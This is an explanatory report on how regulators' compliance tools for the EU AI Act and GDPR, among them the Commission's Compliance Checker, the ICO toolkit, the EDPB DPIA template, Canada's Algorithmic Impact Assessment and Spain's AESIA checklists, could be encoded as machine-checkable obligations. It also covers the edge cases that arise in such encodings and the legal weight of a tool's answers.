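# Turning regulators' compliance tools into machine-checkable obligations for AI systems

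## Legal duties, official tools and machine checking: the basic ideas

Regulators of data protection and artificial intelligence publish checklists, decision trees, templates and questionnaires that turn legal duties into questions an organisation can answer about itself. Researchers and software makers try to state such duties so exactly that a computer can check them. Combining the two would give a company a program that starts from the regulator's questions and reports whether an AI system complies with the law. How much a program can check varies between checklist items, and often within a single item.

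One such line appears in *High-risk AI systems*, a page by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) that summarises part of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The page covers the systems that the Act regulates most heavily without banning them. According to one entry, these must "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy". Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications, a use that the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives as an example of high risk.

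Part of the requirement goes into logic almost unchanged. Under the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, the instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The logical rule is that if the system is high-risk, then its instructions contain an accuracy figure and name a metric. A program can check that in a moment. The requirement can also become a test of the software. The company runs it on a few thousand old applications that experienced recruiters have already sorted, counts the disagreements and compares the total with a limit it set beforehand. But neither the logic nor the test supplies the limit, and Article 15 contains no number. A person has to decide whether nine right answers in ten are enough for a program that helps decide who gets an interview, weigh the harm to wrongly rejected applicants and answer for the result.

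It is easy to lose the hard part of a legal duty when turning it into checkable items. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a page by a German research institute, recasts the same article as yes/no items, including whether the accuracy, error rates and limits are documented and whether robustness test reports exist. A company could truthfully answer yes to both even if its software is wrong half the time.

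### Why regulators publish tools

An official compliance tool is a checklist, decision tree, template, questionnaire or test program that a regulator or government publishes to help organisations meet a legal duty. Each question, control statement or field in the tool is an item. The Compliance Checker is a typical example. According to the European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025), it helps people find out whether the AI Act places obligations on them and what steps to take.

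Small firms are an obvious audience. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI" that amended the AI Act in July 2026, notes in its preamble that most companies in the Union are small or medium-sized, and that most of those are micro or small enterprises. Few firms of that size employ a lawyer who knows the Act. The preamble also cites consistency as a reason for timely guidance and other aids, since without them authorities and firms in different member states may read the same duty differently. Saving officials' time is a likely third motive, though the European Commission mentions only legal certainty and smooth implementation. It launched the Checker beside an online form for sending questions to a team of experts, who have fewer routine questions to answer when the Checker settles them.

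The legislature now requires the Commission to produce some of these tools. Under the amended Article 27, the AI Office (the Commission's own AI regulator) must develop a questionnaire template, "including through an automated tool", for organisations that have to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights. The Commission must also write a simplified documentation form for smaller firms and a template for providers' plans for monitoring their systems once they are on the market. Other tools have a less formal status. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, describes its guide on human oversight as introductory support with no binding force.

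### Rules, standards and encodings

Lawyers call a norm a rule if its content is fixed in advance, as with a numerical limit, and a standard if its content is left to judgement in each case. (Technical standards, which standardisation bodies write for engineers, are something different.) The text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, contains both. It forbids a deployer to act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it, which is a rule. The requirement that people be able to oversee every high-risk system "effectively" is a standard.

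Even this rule is only partly machine-checkable. The two people need "the necessary competence, training and authority", and the requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where Union or national law considers it disproportionate. A program can check that a log contains two names, but not whether the second person knew enough to disagree with the first.

A duty is machine-checkable when a program, given defined inputs, can return "met", "not met" or "unknown" without new legal judgement. "Unknown" is needed because a missing log does not prove that nobody checked the match. Someone must first write a formal specification, which states the duty in a language with exact meaning, such as logic or code. A translation of a provision or item into such a language is called an encoding, and one text can have several.

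The Bundesnetzagentur comes close to writing one already. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, its page sets out the high-risk test with the words AND and OR in capitals:

high-risk = (the AI is itself a regulated product OR a safety component of one) AND the product law requires third-party conformity assessment

Conformity assessment is the check, before sale, that a product meets its legal requirements. The brackets matter because most programming languages evaluate AND before OR. A programmer who leaves them out gets a different test, under which an AI system that is itself a regulated product is always high-risk. The two encodings disagree only when the AI system is itself a regulated product and the law requires no third-party assessment. An edge case is a minimal combination of facts for which two encodings give different results.

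That disagreement is a slip, and the page's own wording settles it. Others come from the law. Systems intended for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, are also high-risk, but Article 6(3) exempts those that pose no significant risk of harm. The Bundesnetzagentur lists four descriptions that earn the exemption:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it only improves the result of a finished human activity;
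- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, absent proper human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is high-risk even if it fits one of the four descriptions. Under this wording, the descriptions alone decide whether any other system is exempt. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, treat them as conditions that indicate the absence of significant risk, and point out that the Act defines no general criteria. An encoding of that reading also needs to know whether the system in fact poses a significant risk, which only a person can judge. For example, a program might merely convert job applications into a common format but sometimes lose pages. The German wording exempts it because the task is narrow and procedural. On the other reading it might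 not be exempt, because an applicant could miss out on a job over a lost page.

The phrase "narrow procedural task" surely covers converting files and surely excludes ranking candidates, but it may or may not cover setting aside every application that lacks a stated qualification. Legal theorists call this property of general words "open texture", meaning that nothing settles in advance how the words apply to cases nobody foresaw.

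Logic alone cannot check a requirement about how a system behaves. An evaluation suite is a set of tests that someone runs on an AI system to offer the scores as evidence about a requirement. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The article gives no thresholds, so in practice the provider picks them unless a technical standard does. Gasiola and colleagues see a danger of "risk hacking" when measurement is left to the firms that gain from a low result. Providers could choose methods that place their systems in a lower risk class than they belong in.

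### What the GDPR requires

Two duties in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, explain much of the demand for official tools. Article 5(2) requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to follow the data protection principles and to be able to demonstrate that it does. A controller that behaves well but keeps no evidence is therefore in breach. A completed, dated checklist is one form of evidence.

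Article 35 requires the controller to carry out a written data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The DPIA must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to address them. A program can check that all four parts are present, but proportionality is clearly a standard, and applying it takes judgement.

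The AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights. If a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) already covers some of the required information, the amended Article 27 lets deployers cross-refer to the DPIA or copy parts of it.

### The AI Act in outline

The Act applies to AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines these, in essence, as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Act sorts its duties roughly as follows.

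- Prohibited practices. The European Commission counts nine, among them social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.
- High-risk systems. These are either products, or safety components of products, under the laws listed in Annex I, or systems for the sensitive uses in Annex III. That annex covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement.
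- Transparency duties. Article 50 includes an obligation to mark AI-generated content.
- General-purpose models. Providers of models with many uses, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have a chapter to themselves.
- The rest. The Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct and otherwise leaves these systems almost alone. One duty remains for every provider and deployer: to support AI literacy among their staff.

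The Commission presents the scheme as a pyramid of four risk levels. Gasiola and colleagues count three, because legal scholars have argued that the transparency duties do not form a separate level. A system can be high-risk and also subject to transparency duties, so a checker whose decision tree stops at the first matching category would miss one set of duties.

Duties also depend on role. According to the definition that the Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, a provider develops an AI system or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The company that sells the sorting software is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. Roles can be unclear when development is outsourced. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies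 as an open problem how much control a firm must have over a contractor's work before it counts as having a system "developed". Restatements of the law can also differ on which role has a duty. Fraunhofer FOKUS lists Article 15 as a duty of both providers and deployers, whereas the Bundesnetzagentur points to Article 16(a), which makes the provider responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements. If a checker followed the Fraunhofer list, employers would have to answer questions about the accuracy of software they had only bought.

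Those requirements fill Articles 9 to 15:

- Article 9: run a risk management system throughout the system's life and bring the remaining risk down to a level "judged to be acceptable".
- Article 10: use training, validation and testing data that meet set quality criteria.
- Article 11: draw up technical documentation, before the system goes on the market, that demonstrates compliance.
- Article 12: build the system so that it records events automatically.
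- Article 13: supply instructions for use and make the output clear enough for deployers to interpret.
- Article 14: design the system so that people can effectively oversee it, and can halt it with a stop button or similar procedure.
- Article 15: achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and declare the accuracy.

### Dates and changes after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus moved them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The new dates are in the amended Article 113, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* matches them. Older guidance often has the old dates.

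| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, including transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content |
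| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties, Annex I |

The duties do not apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The European Parliament and Council also changed the content of several duties. Article 4 now requires firms to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but expressly does not require them to guarantee any level of it, so evidence of training counts for more than test scores. A new Article 4a widens the circumstances in which firms may process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. Articles 9 and 12 to 15 keep their wording. However, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where product laws already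 give equivalent protection, and it may limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to products covered by those laws.

The high-risk test has also changed, which is a problem for anyone who has already encoded it. A product that needs third-party assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer meets the second half of the test. For most purposes, machinery now falls under its own sectoral law, which is to receive matching AI requirements by August 2028. The Bundesnetzagentur's page reflects the earlier law and includes radio equipment and machinery among its examples without either qualification, so a faithful encoding of the page would now give wrong answers about both.

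Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standardisation bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Harmonised standards are technical standards that give those who follow them a presumption of compliance. The first came out in October 2026 and covers providers' quality management. The others are still in development, so the company with the sorting software has no harmonised standard for the appropriate level of accuracy.

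## The main official tools, what they ask and what they return

The company with the sorting software can choose among several official tools, which differ in how much a programmer could reuse. A decision tree already contains conditions and consequences, though its publisher may hide them. Spreadsheets of controls list every item but seldom show which ones apply to whom. Templates are mostly boxes for prose. Canada has gone furthest, with a questionnaire that converts answers into legal consequences using arithmetic anyone can repeat.

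### Decision trees for the AI Act

The European Commission launched its Compliance Checker, an online questionnaire in which each answer determines the next question, on 8 October 2025. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined twelve such checkers in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, and only the Commission's came from a public authority. Users need no account, and the program follows fixed rules instead of using AI to interpret the answers. In August 2026 the tool was still labelled "beta" and available only in English, according to its page, the European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker*. The page has no question count or diagram of the branching, so a programmer who wants the logic has to reconstruct it by clicking through every path.

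A law firm has tried some of those paths. In ZwillGen's *The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025), the testers describe what happens when a user does not know whether a product counts as an AI system at all. The user gets five boxes with wording from the Act's definition. The testers ticked three, and the checker concluded that the product was not an AI system under the Act. The underlying rule is apparently a plain conjunction:

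AI system = box 1 AND box 2 AND box 3 AND box 4 AND box 5

An empty box can mean "no" or "I don't know", and this rule treats the two alike. A firm that cannot tell how much autonomy the definition requires may leave that box empty and get the result that it has no duties. A machine-checkable version would need "unknown" as a third answer, at least for this question.

Users also have to state their own role and whether they have a general-purpose model or a system built on one. ZwillGen found that its clients need the most help with these questions. The checker can also identify the role itself. In one run it classified the testers as a provider, and Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, lists identifying the organisation's possible role among the tool's functions. The pop-up notes beside the questions mostly repeat official text, but a few add interpretation. One, for instance, explains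 that collecting voice samples is allowed, which helps clarify the ban on scraping facial images. Anyone encoding the checker would want those notes as well as the questions, because the article itself lacks this interpretation.

The user gets a short report at the end. Tao and colleagues wrote fact sheets for six imaginary cases, including a provider of CV-screening software, and entered them into eight questionnaires. The Commission's reports averaged 335 words, about three quarters of them on obligations. They covered the user's role, the kind of product, the risk level and the AI literacy duty, and linked to the relevant articles, but they didn't give a legal justification for the classification or instructions on what to do next. A company can therefore see which duties the checker assigned to it, but not which of its answers determined the result.

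Germany's Bundesnetzagentur (2025) had opened a similar tool three months earlier, on 3 July 2025. Its "compliance compass" is mainly for smaller businesses and start-ups. Bundesnetzagentur's *Die Risikoklassifizierung nach der KI-Verordnung* (2025), a slide presentation from that September, explains the design. In under 15 minutes, a user can find out whether a system is prohibited, high-risk or subject to transparency duties. The questions follow Articles 2, 3, 5, 6 and 50, and each comes with an article reference and a short description. Users can check one of these topics alone or all of them, so someone whose system is classified as high-risk should not miss a transparency duty. The slides don't include the number of questions or a map of the branches.

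The agency's web page and the slide give different versions of the high-risk test. On the web page, the four descriptions determine which systems for sensitive uses are exempt. On the slide, such a system is high-risk if its use poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The file converter that sometimes loses pages could therefore be high-risk under one version and exempt under the other. The slide probably just simplifies the test for businesses, but a programmer who used it as the source would write a different rule.

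The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), an unofficial tool from the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, shows its branching openly. It lists each question with its number, the permitted answers, the next question for each answer and the source article. This openness makes faults easier to find. For example, question HR5 requires a yes or no answer on whether the system poses a significant risk of harm, and a hint below it explains that the system does not if one of the listed conditions holds. Users who follow the hint check those conditions, while users who skip it judge the risk directly, so they can give different answers on identical facts.

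The *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* on artificialintelligenceact.eu also has a dated change log, which records that an early version had a bug that kept deployers from receiving their obligations. In April 2025 the developers moved the high-risk questions earlier, because some organisations become providers partway through the form and it had to establish that sooner. The order of the questions is therefore part of the logic, so copying the questions without their order loses some of that logic.

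Neither official tool has a comparable public log. The Bundesnetzagentur promised to update the compass regularly, but in November 2026 its AI start page still gave August 2027 as the date of full application. The Digital Omnibus has made that date obsolete. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. Before encoding the compass, a programmer would have to test it on a few cases where the old and new law differ, such as radio equipment.

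### The UK's lists of risks and controls

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), publishes two lists for organisations that use AI on personal data. The older one is a spreadsheet called the AI and data protection risk toolkit. The ICO released an alpha version in March 2021, a beta in July 2021 and version 1.0 in May 2022. *The ICO launches an AI and data protection risk toolkit* (Halford, 2022) describes ten risk areas that follow the principles of the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's GDPR that Britain kept after leaving the EU. The ICO links the risks to legal provisions and its own guidance, and proposes practical steps to reduce them.

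The ICO labels each step "must" for a legal requirement, "should" for best practice, or "could" for optional good practice. Few regulators label their advice so clearly. The labels help an encoder because a program that treated all three alike would report a breach of law when a firm had only declined a suggestion. But "must" reflects the ICO's reading of a legal provision, so an encoder would still have to compare it with the provision's text.

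The toolkit appears not to have changed since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended UK data protection law. The ICO's download page, *AI and data protection risk toolkit*, has a notice that all of the Act's data protection provisions are in force, but no mention of a new edition of the Excel file. This matters particularly for AI because the Act replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, on decisions made without human involvement, with Articles 22A to 22D. In 2022, the ICO gave "meaningful human review" of such decisions as an example of the toolkit's content.

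The newer list is the AI part of the ICO's audit framework, which is published as web pages. The page on governance and lawfulness has eleven control measures. Each has a sentence describing the desired outcome, a paragraph on the risk and the articles that the organisation may breach, then "ways to meet our expectations" and "options to consider". One control is that the organisation has documented the system's purpose in a data protection impact assessment. Its risk paragraph refers to Article 35, and its expectations include finishing the assessment before processing starts and getting senior management to sign it off. A program could check these two expectations from two dates and a signature.

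The ICO's material is more useful for writing machine-checkable obligations than a bare list of questions, because it often names the evidence the ICO expects, such as audit reports, a log of when and how people consented, or a record of every software change. Its references to the law are less precise. For example, the control on handling people's requests about their data cites Articles 12 to 22 together, so a program could report a failure without identifying which right was at stake.

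Some items also need correcting before anyone can encode them. One control requires an approach that ensures either that nobody has used personal information beyond its original purpose "or" that "there has been a change in lawful basis" in the supply chain. Under a literal reading, a change in lawful basis satisfies the control. But the ICO warns against inappropriate changes of that kind in the paragraph on risk, and its expectations include a check that no change has happened. It presumably meant to require that the lawful basis had not changed. A human auditor would notice this and carry on, but a literal encoding would pass the firms that the ICO is worried about.

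The page has no revision date. In January 2026, it still cited the old Article 22 and showed no sign of having been revised for the 2025 Act.

### The European templates

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, is producing common forms for duties under the GDPR. The most substantial is the *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), a Word document. The Board adopted version 1.0 on 10 March 2026 and released it on 14 April with a separate explainer. A finished form ends with one of four decisions: rejected, approved, conditionally approved, or sent to the supervisory authority for consultation.

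Much of the form is more structured than a typical DPIA. The controller ticks its reasons for conducting the DPIA, including the three situations in Article 35(3) and nine warning signs from official guidance. The form has six boxes for the legal basis under Article 6(1) and ten for the exceptions that permit the use of sensitive data under Article 9(2). The controller marks each protective measure as planned, partially implemented or implemented.

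The tables also refer to one another, and from those references a programmer can derive rules that the EDPB never wrote down as such. Suppose an employer uses the sorting software and lists applicants' disabilities among the data it processes. The form has a box for health data beside that entry. A later table, "considering 1.1.a", requires a ground for lifting the ban on processing such data. The rule would be:

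if an entry in table 1.1.a is special category data, then table 2.1.b contains a row for it with at least one ground ticked and a justification

A program can find the missing row. Whether the chosen ground really applies to a job applicant's disability is for a lawyer.

The risk section is harder to automate. The EDPB lets controllers use any method and describe their own scale, often with two to five levels, so a "3" from one firm may mean something different from a "3" at another. A footnote rules out multiplying likelihood by severity, because a risk may be unacceptable if its possible consequences are very serious, however unlikely they are. On a scale of one to five, a catastrophic but very unlikely event scores 5 × 1 = 5, while a moderate and fairly unlikely one scores 3 × 2 = 6. A program that blocks scores of 6 or more would therefore block the moderate risk but allow the catastrophic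 one.

The form has one open box each for necessity and proportionality. The controller has to show that the processing is effective and the least intrusive option, weigh its benefits against its effects on people, and provide evidence for both. A program cannot grade these answers without new legal judgement. The final decision again depends partly on logical rules, since "approved" requires that the residual risks are acceptable and that no national law requires consultation or prior authorisation. Software could therefore catch a form that approves processing while its risk table still contains an unacceptable entry.

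The public consultation closed on 9 June 2026, and no final version seems to have followed yet. Once there is one, every national authority will start adopting the template under the plan in the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), either as its only template or as a "meta-template" that national forms must follow. Until then its use is voluntary, though *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*, a note by the law firm Matheson, points out that a proposed law could make a common template compulsory. The consultation may change the template's fields, so anyone encoding them would do well to wait for the final version, or at least to keep the version number with every rule.

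The Board is preparing a second form, for reporting data breaches to an authority. Digital Watch, in *EDPB adopts common data breach notification template for GDPR compliance*, reports that the form has predefined fields and response options for the information that Article 33 of the GDPR requires. The consultation ran until 5 August 2026, after which the Board was to set a timetable for the national authorities. Breach reports mainly record facts, so a program can handle them better than impact assessments. It can check the usual 72-hour deadline by simple subtraction once the organisation has established when it became aware of the breach, though that time can be disputed.

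In late 2025, the EDPB asked the public which templates would help most and received 82 contributions. In its report on the answers, it commits to three more in 2026 and 2027: a record of processing activities, a privacy notice, and a "template or flowchart" for assessing legitimate interests. If the EDPB chooses the flowchart, controllers will have an official decision tree for one of the GDPR's most contested balancing tests.

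### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is the most computable of these tools. Federal departments must complete it before they put an automated decision system into production. These systems are software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. The current version, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dates from 28 May 2026. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and every answer carries points.

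The risk questions fall into six areas.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total (raw impact score) | 65 | 169 |

Questions about impact and data account for 107 of the 169 points, so a simple program that handles a lot of sensitive data can outscore a complex one that does not. The mitigation questions, which cover areas such as consultation, data quality, audit trails and privacy, are scored separately, up to a maximum of 77 points.

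The department first adds up its risk points to get the raw impact score. It deducts 15% from that score only if it has earned at least 80% of the mitigation points. It then converts the result to a percentage, which determines the impact level: up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and 76% or more is Level IV (very high). The Secretariat does not say what the percentage is a share of, but it is presumably the maximum raw score of 169.

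Suppose a department's system has a raw score of 90. The threshold for the deduction is 80% of 77, or 61.6 points, so the department gets the deduction with 62 mitigation points but not with 61.

| | 61 mitigation points | 62 mitigation points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of the 77 available | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Score after any deduction | 90 | 76.5 |
| Percentage of 169 | 53.3% | 45.3% |
| Impact level | III | II |

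One point of mitigation moves the system from high to moderate impact, which changes the department's duties. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must apply the Appendix C requirements for their system's impact level, including the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement in decisions. Other duties, such as consulting the department's lawyers, monitoring outcomes and giving people a way to challenge a decision, are the same at every level. To lower the level, a department must complete a new assessment with updated information, because carrying out the measures that the level requires is not enough.

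The published bands also leave small gaps. A raw score of 86 without the deduction comes to 50.9%, which lies between Level II and Level III. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives Level III, while cutting off the decimals gives Level II, so two programmers could follow the Secretariat's description faithfully and assign this system different levels. They could settle the question by checking the source code, which the government publishes with the tool under an open licence, according to donnees.iriu.ca's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a copy of the official data record.

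The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but it can understate risk. For example, a department that has not found out how its system affects disabled people gets a lower impact score than one that has looked and found a problem. A program would be more careful than the official tool if it returned "unknown" for such questions, or computed the level under both the best and the worst answer.

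The formats are convenient for programmers. The web form in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* keeps the answers on the user's computer, and the user can save and reload them as JSON, a common text format for structured data. Departments must publish their final results, and the Government of Canada offers some of these as JSON on its open data portal. One completed form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that prioritises recalculations of employment insurance claims, shows the points beside the answers, so someone who rewrites the scoring can test the new code against real forms. The published files cannot show whether the answers were true, and the Secretariat asks departments only to have documentary evidence ready on request.

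Checking a past result requires the version of the questionnaire that produced it. The tool's public record dates from January 2020, and in 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat counted 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, 21 fewer in total than today. A program that applied the current scoring to an old file would find no answers to the newer questions. It would then follow the instruction about unknown answers and give those questions their lowest scores, which could make the assessed system look less risky than it is.

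### Spain's checklists and other self-assessment lists

The Spanish supervisor's material covers how a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements, which the decision trees largely leave out. AESIA (2025) published two introductory guides, thirteen technical guides and a set of checklists on 16 December 2025. They grew out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies tried out compliance with the Act before its duties applied. AESIA's *Checklist manual for requirements guidelines* (2025) explains how to use the checklists, which are Excel files for twelve requirements, including risk management, human oversight and incident reporting. The law firm Alston & Bird counts thirteen files, one more than the number of requirements the manual lists.

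Every file has nine tabs. Five hold explanations, including the text of the article and a list of recommended measures with guiding questions. The company does its self-assessment in the other four. Each row pairs one measure with one section of the article, so the measures are linked to the law more precisely than the ICO's controls are. The company enters how difficult it expects the measure to be and picks one of eight "maturity levels". The spreadsheet then fills in a column that becomes the company's plan for closing the gaps.

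The levels combine two facts about a measure, whether the company has documented it and whether it has implemented it.

| | Not implemented | Implementation under way | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not documented | L1 | – | L6 |
| Documentation under way | L2 | – | L7 |
| Documented | L3 | L4 | L5 |

Two cells are empty, so a company that is halfway through both implementation and documentation, surely a common situation, has no level to choose. The level numbers also do not form a scale, because L5 is better than L6 and L7. An encoder should store documentation and implementation as separate fields and ignore the level numbers, which someone might otherwise average.

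Level L8 means that the measure is not necessary for this system. AESIA has good reason to include this level, since not every measure suits every system, but it lets a company remove an item from its plan on its own judgement. A company that meets the article in some other way can add its own measure and attach a file describing it. Additions are checked more closely than removals in the sandbox, where the Spanish state secretariat for digitalisation accepts or rejects them, with outside experts if necessary. A company that downloads the spreadsheet on its own has no such built-in reviewer.

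The checklists date from 10 December 2025, before the Digital Omnibus. In June 2026, AESIA was still promising to update them once the EU had approved the Omnibus. The changes probably affect the checklists little, because the wording of Articles 9 and 12 to 15 stayed the same.

Other self-assessment lists are less closely tied to a legal text. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), the European forerunner of these checklists, in July 2020, nine months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Its questions therefore follow seven ethical requirements, such as transparency and accountability, rather than articles of the Act. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, offers checklists with its guidance on developing AI under the GDPR. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards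 and Technology (NIST) publishes a Playbook of suggested actions for its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, grouped under govern, map, measure and manage. A program could check whether a company had followed a suggestion in the Playbook, but a "not met" result would not by itself indicate a breach of any law.

### Choosing a source to encode

No single tool offers everything an encoder needs. Canada's is the easiest to reproduce exactly, but its points reflect the Canadian government's view of what makes a system risky and can't be used to interpret the AI Act. For the Act, the most promising approach is to use the Commission's or the German questions to establish whether a company has duties and in what role, then use AESIA's rows to break those duties into measures. Both would need checking against the amended text. For data protection, the EDPB's form is better structured, but the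 ICO's audit framework describes evidence better.

| Tool | Explicit branching | Link to a legal provision | Stated evidence | Open format | Version history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's Compliance Checker | Yes, visible only by clicking through | Articles in the results | User's own answers | No, web form | "Beta", no public log |
| German compliance compass | Yes, visible only by clicking through | Article for each question | User's own answers | No, web form | Updates promised, no public log |
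| ICO risk toolkit | No, list by risk area | Provisions and guidance for the risks | Practical steps in three classes | Excel | Alpha, beta, version 1.0 |
| ICO audit framework, AI part | No | Articles for each control, sometimes a long range | Often specific: logs, sign-offs, reports | Web page | No revision date |
| EDPB's DPIA template | Partly, through cross-references and the final decision | GDPR articles in many fields | Justification throughout, evidence for necessity and proportionality | Word | Version table, so far only 1.0 |
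| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Fixed scoring rule | Level leads to Appendix C of the directive | Documents on request | JSON, open licence, public source code | Public since 2020, dated revisions |
| AESIA's checklists | No, apart from the automatic plan column | Section of an article for each row | Documentation status, file for a company's own measures | Excel | One revision date |

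## What legal weight a tool's answer carries

Suppose the company with the sorting software fills in the Commission's Compliance Checker, leaves two boxes of the definition empty because it is unsure about them, and gets the result that its product is not an AI system. It therefore does nothing about Articles 9 to 15. If a national authority investigates in 2028, it will apply the Act's own definition to the software. The checker's answer will not prevent the authority from finding a breach and ordering the company to comply.

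The tool's answer may still affect the fine. Article 99 of the AI Act requires authorities to consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent. Under Article 80, a provider that wrongly treats a system for a sensitive use as exempt faces a fine if it did so to get around the high-risk requirements. A saved report with truthful answers would help the company show that it made an honest mistake. The authority could reply that a company unsure about two boxes should have asked someone, for instance by using the form on the same website to send questions to the Commission's experts.

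### What the disclaimers rule out

The European Commission presented the checker as a way for organisations to "determine whether they are subject to legal obligations", but its *Legal notice* for the same site describes the information as "not professional or legal advice" and "not necessarily comprehensive, complete, accurate or up to date". The Commission accepts no liability for the information, and only the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, has legal effect. The Czech telecoms regulator (CTU) adds in *Calculator* that the checker's output "does not constitute an official position of the European Commission", and recommends showing any result to a lawyer before acting on it. Few small firms have a lawyer to consult, so many would remain unsure of their obligations.

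The law firm RPC accepts the disclaimers. In *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk* (2026), it recommends using the checker early but treating its results as "indicative rather than determinative", because the checker cannot account for the nuances of a particular system or business model.

The disclaimers also make it harder to claim protection later. Under the EU principle of legitimate expectations, people can hold an authority to its assurances only if these were precise, unconditional and consistent. A report that comes with a warning that it may be wrong can hardly count as an unconditional assurance. Even a formal decision may not protect a company. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that companies could not escape a fine on the ground that a lawyer's advice or a national authority's decision had led them to believe their conduct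 was lawful. Authorities may be more lenient under the AI Act, but an online questionnaire is a weaker excuse than either of those. The Commission's report carries little more legal weight than one from an unofficial checker, such as the non-profit one that drew an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, according to Tao and colleagues.

Data protection tools have similar limits. The law firm EM Law (2022) explains that the ICO's AI toolkit does not replace a DPIA or "ensure compliance with UK GDPR". The firm still recommends the toolkit, because a risk assessment done before problems arise shows genuine effort, while the ICO "does not look kindly on retrospective risk analysis". That advice is sensible, but the firm goes too far when it concludes that organisations which use the toolkit "will demonstrate compliance". The processing may still be unlawful even if a completed spreadsheet shows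 that someone thought about the risks.

### Texts with more legal weight

Some official texts give more help to an organisation that has broken the law, or that an authority accuses of breaking it. The table lists these texts from the weakest effect to the strongest.

| Kind of text | Example | Effect in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | Commission's Compliance Checker | No promised effect; may help to show good faith |
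| Guidance that the regulator takes into account | Code of practice for general-purpose models | Can reduce the fine |
| Approved code or certification under the GDPR | Europrivacy seal | Counts as evidence of compliance; can reduce the fine |
| Harmonised technical standard | EN 18286 on quality management | Authority presumes conformity until it can show otherwise |
| Statutory defence | Texas law on AI | No liability under that law |

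Regulators often publish guidance on how they read a law without promising to follow it. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commission had draft guidelines out on which AI systems are high-risk, including how to treat complex or interconnected ones. National authorities will probably follow the final version, but courts don't have to.

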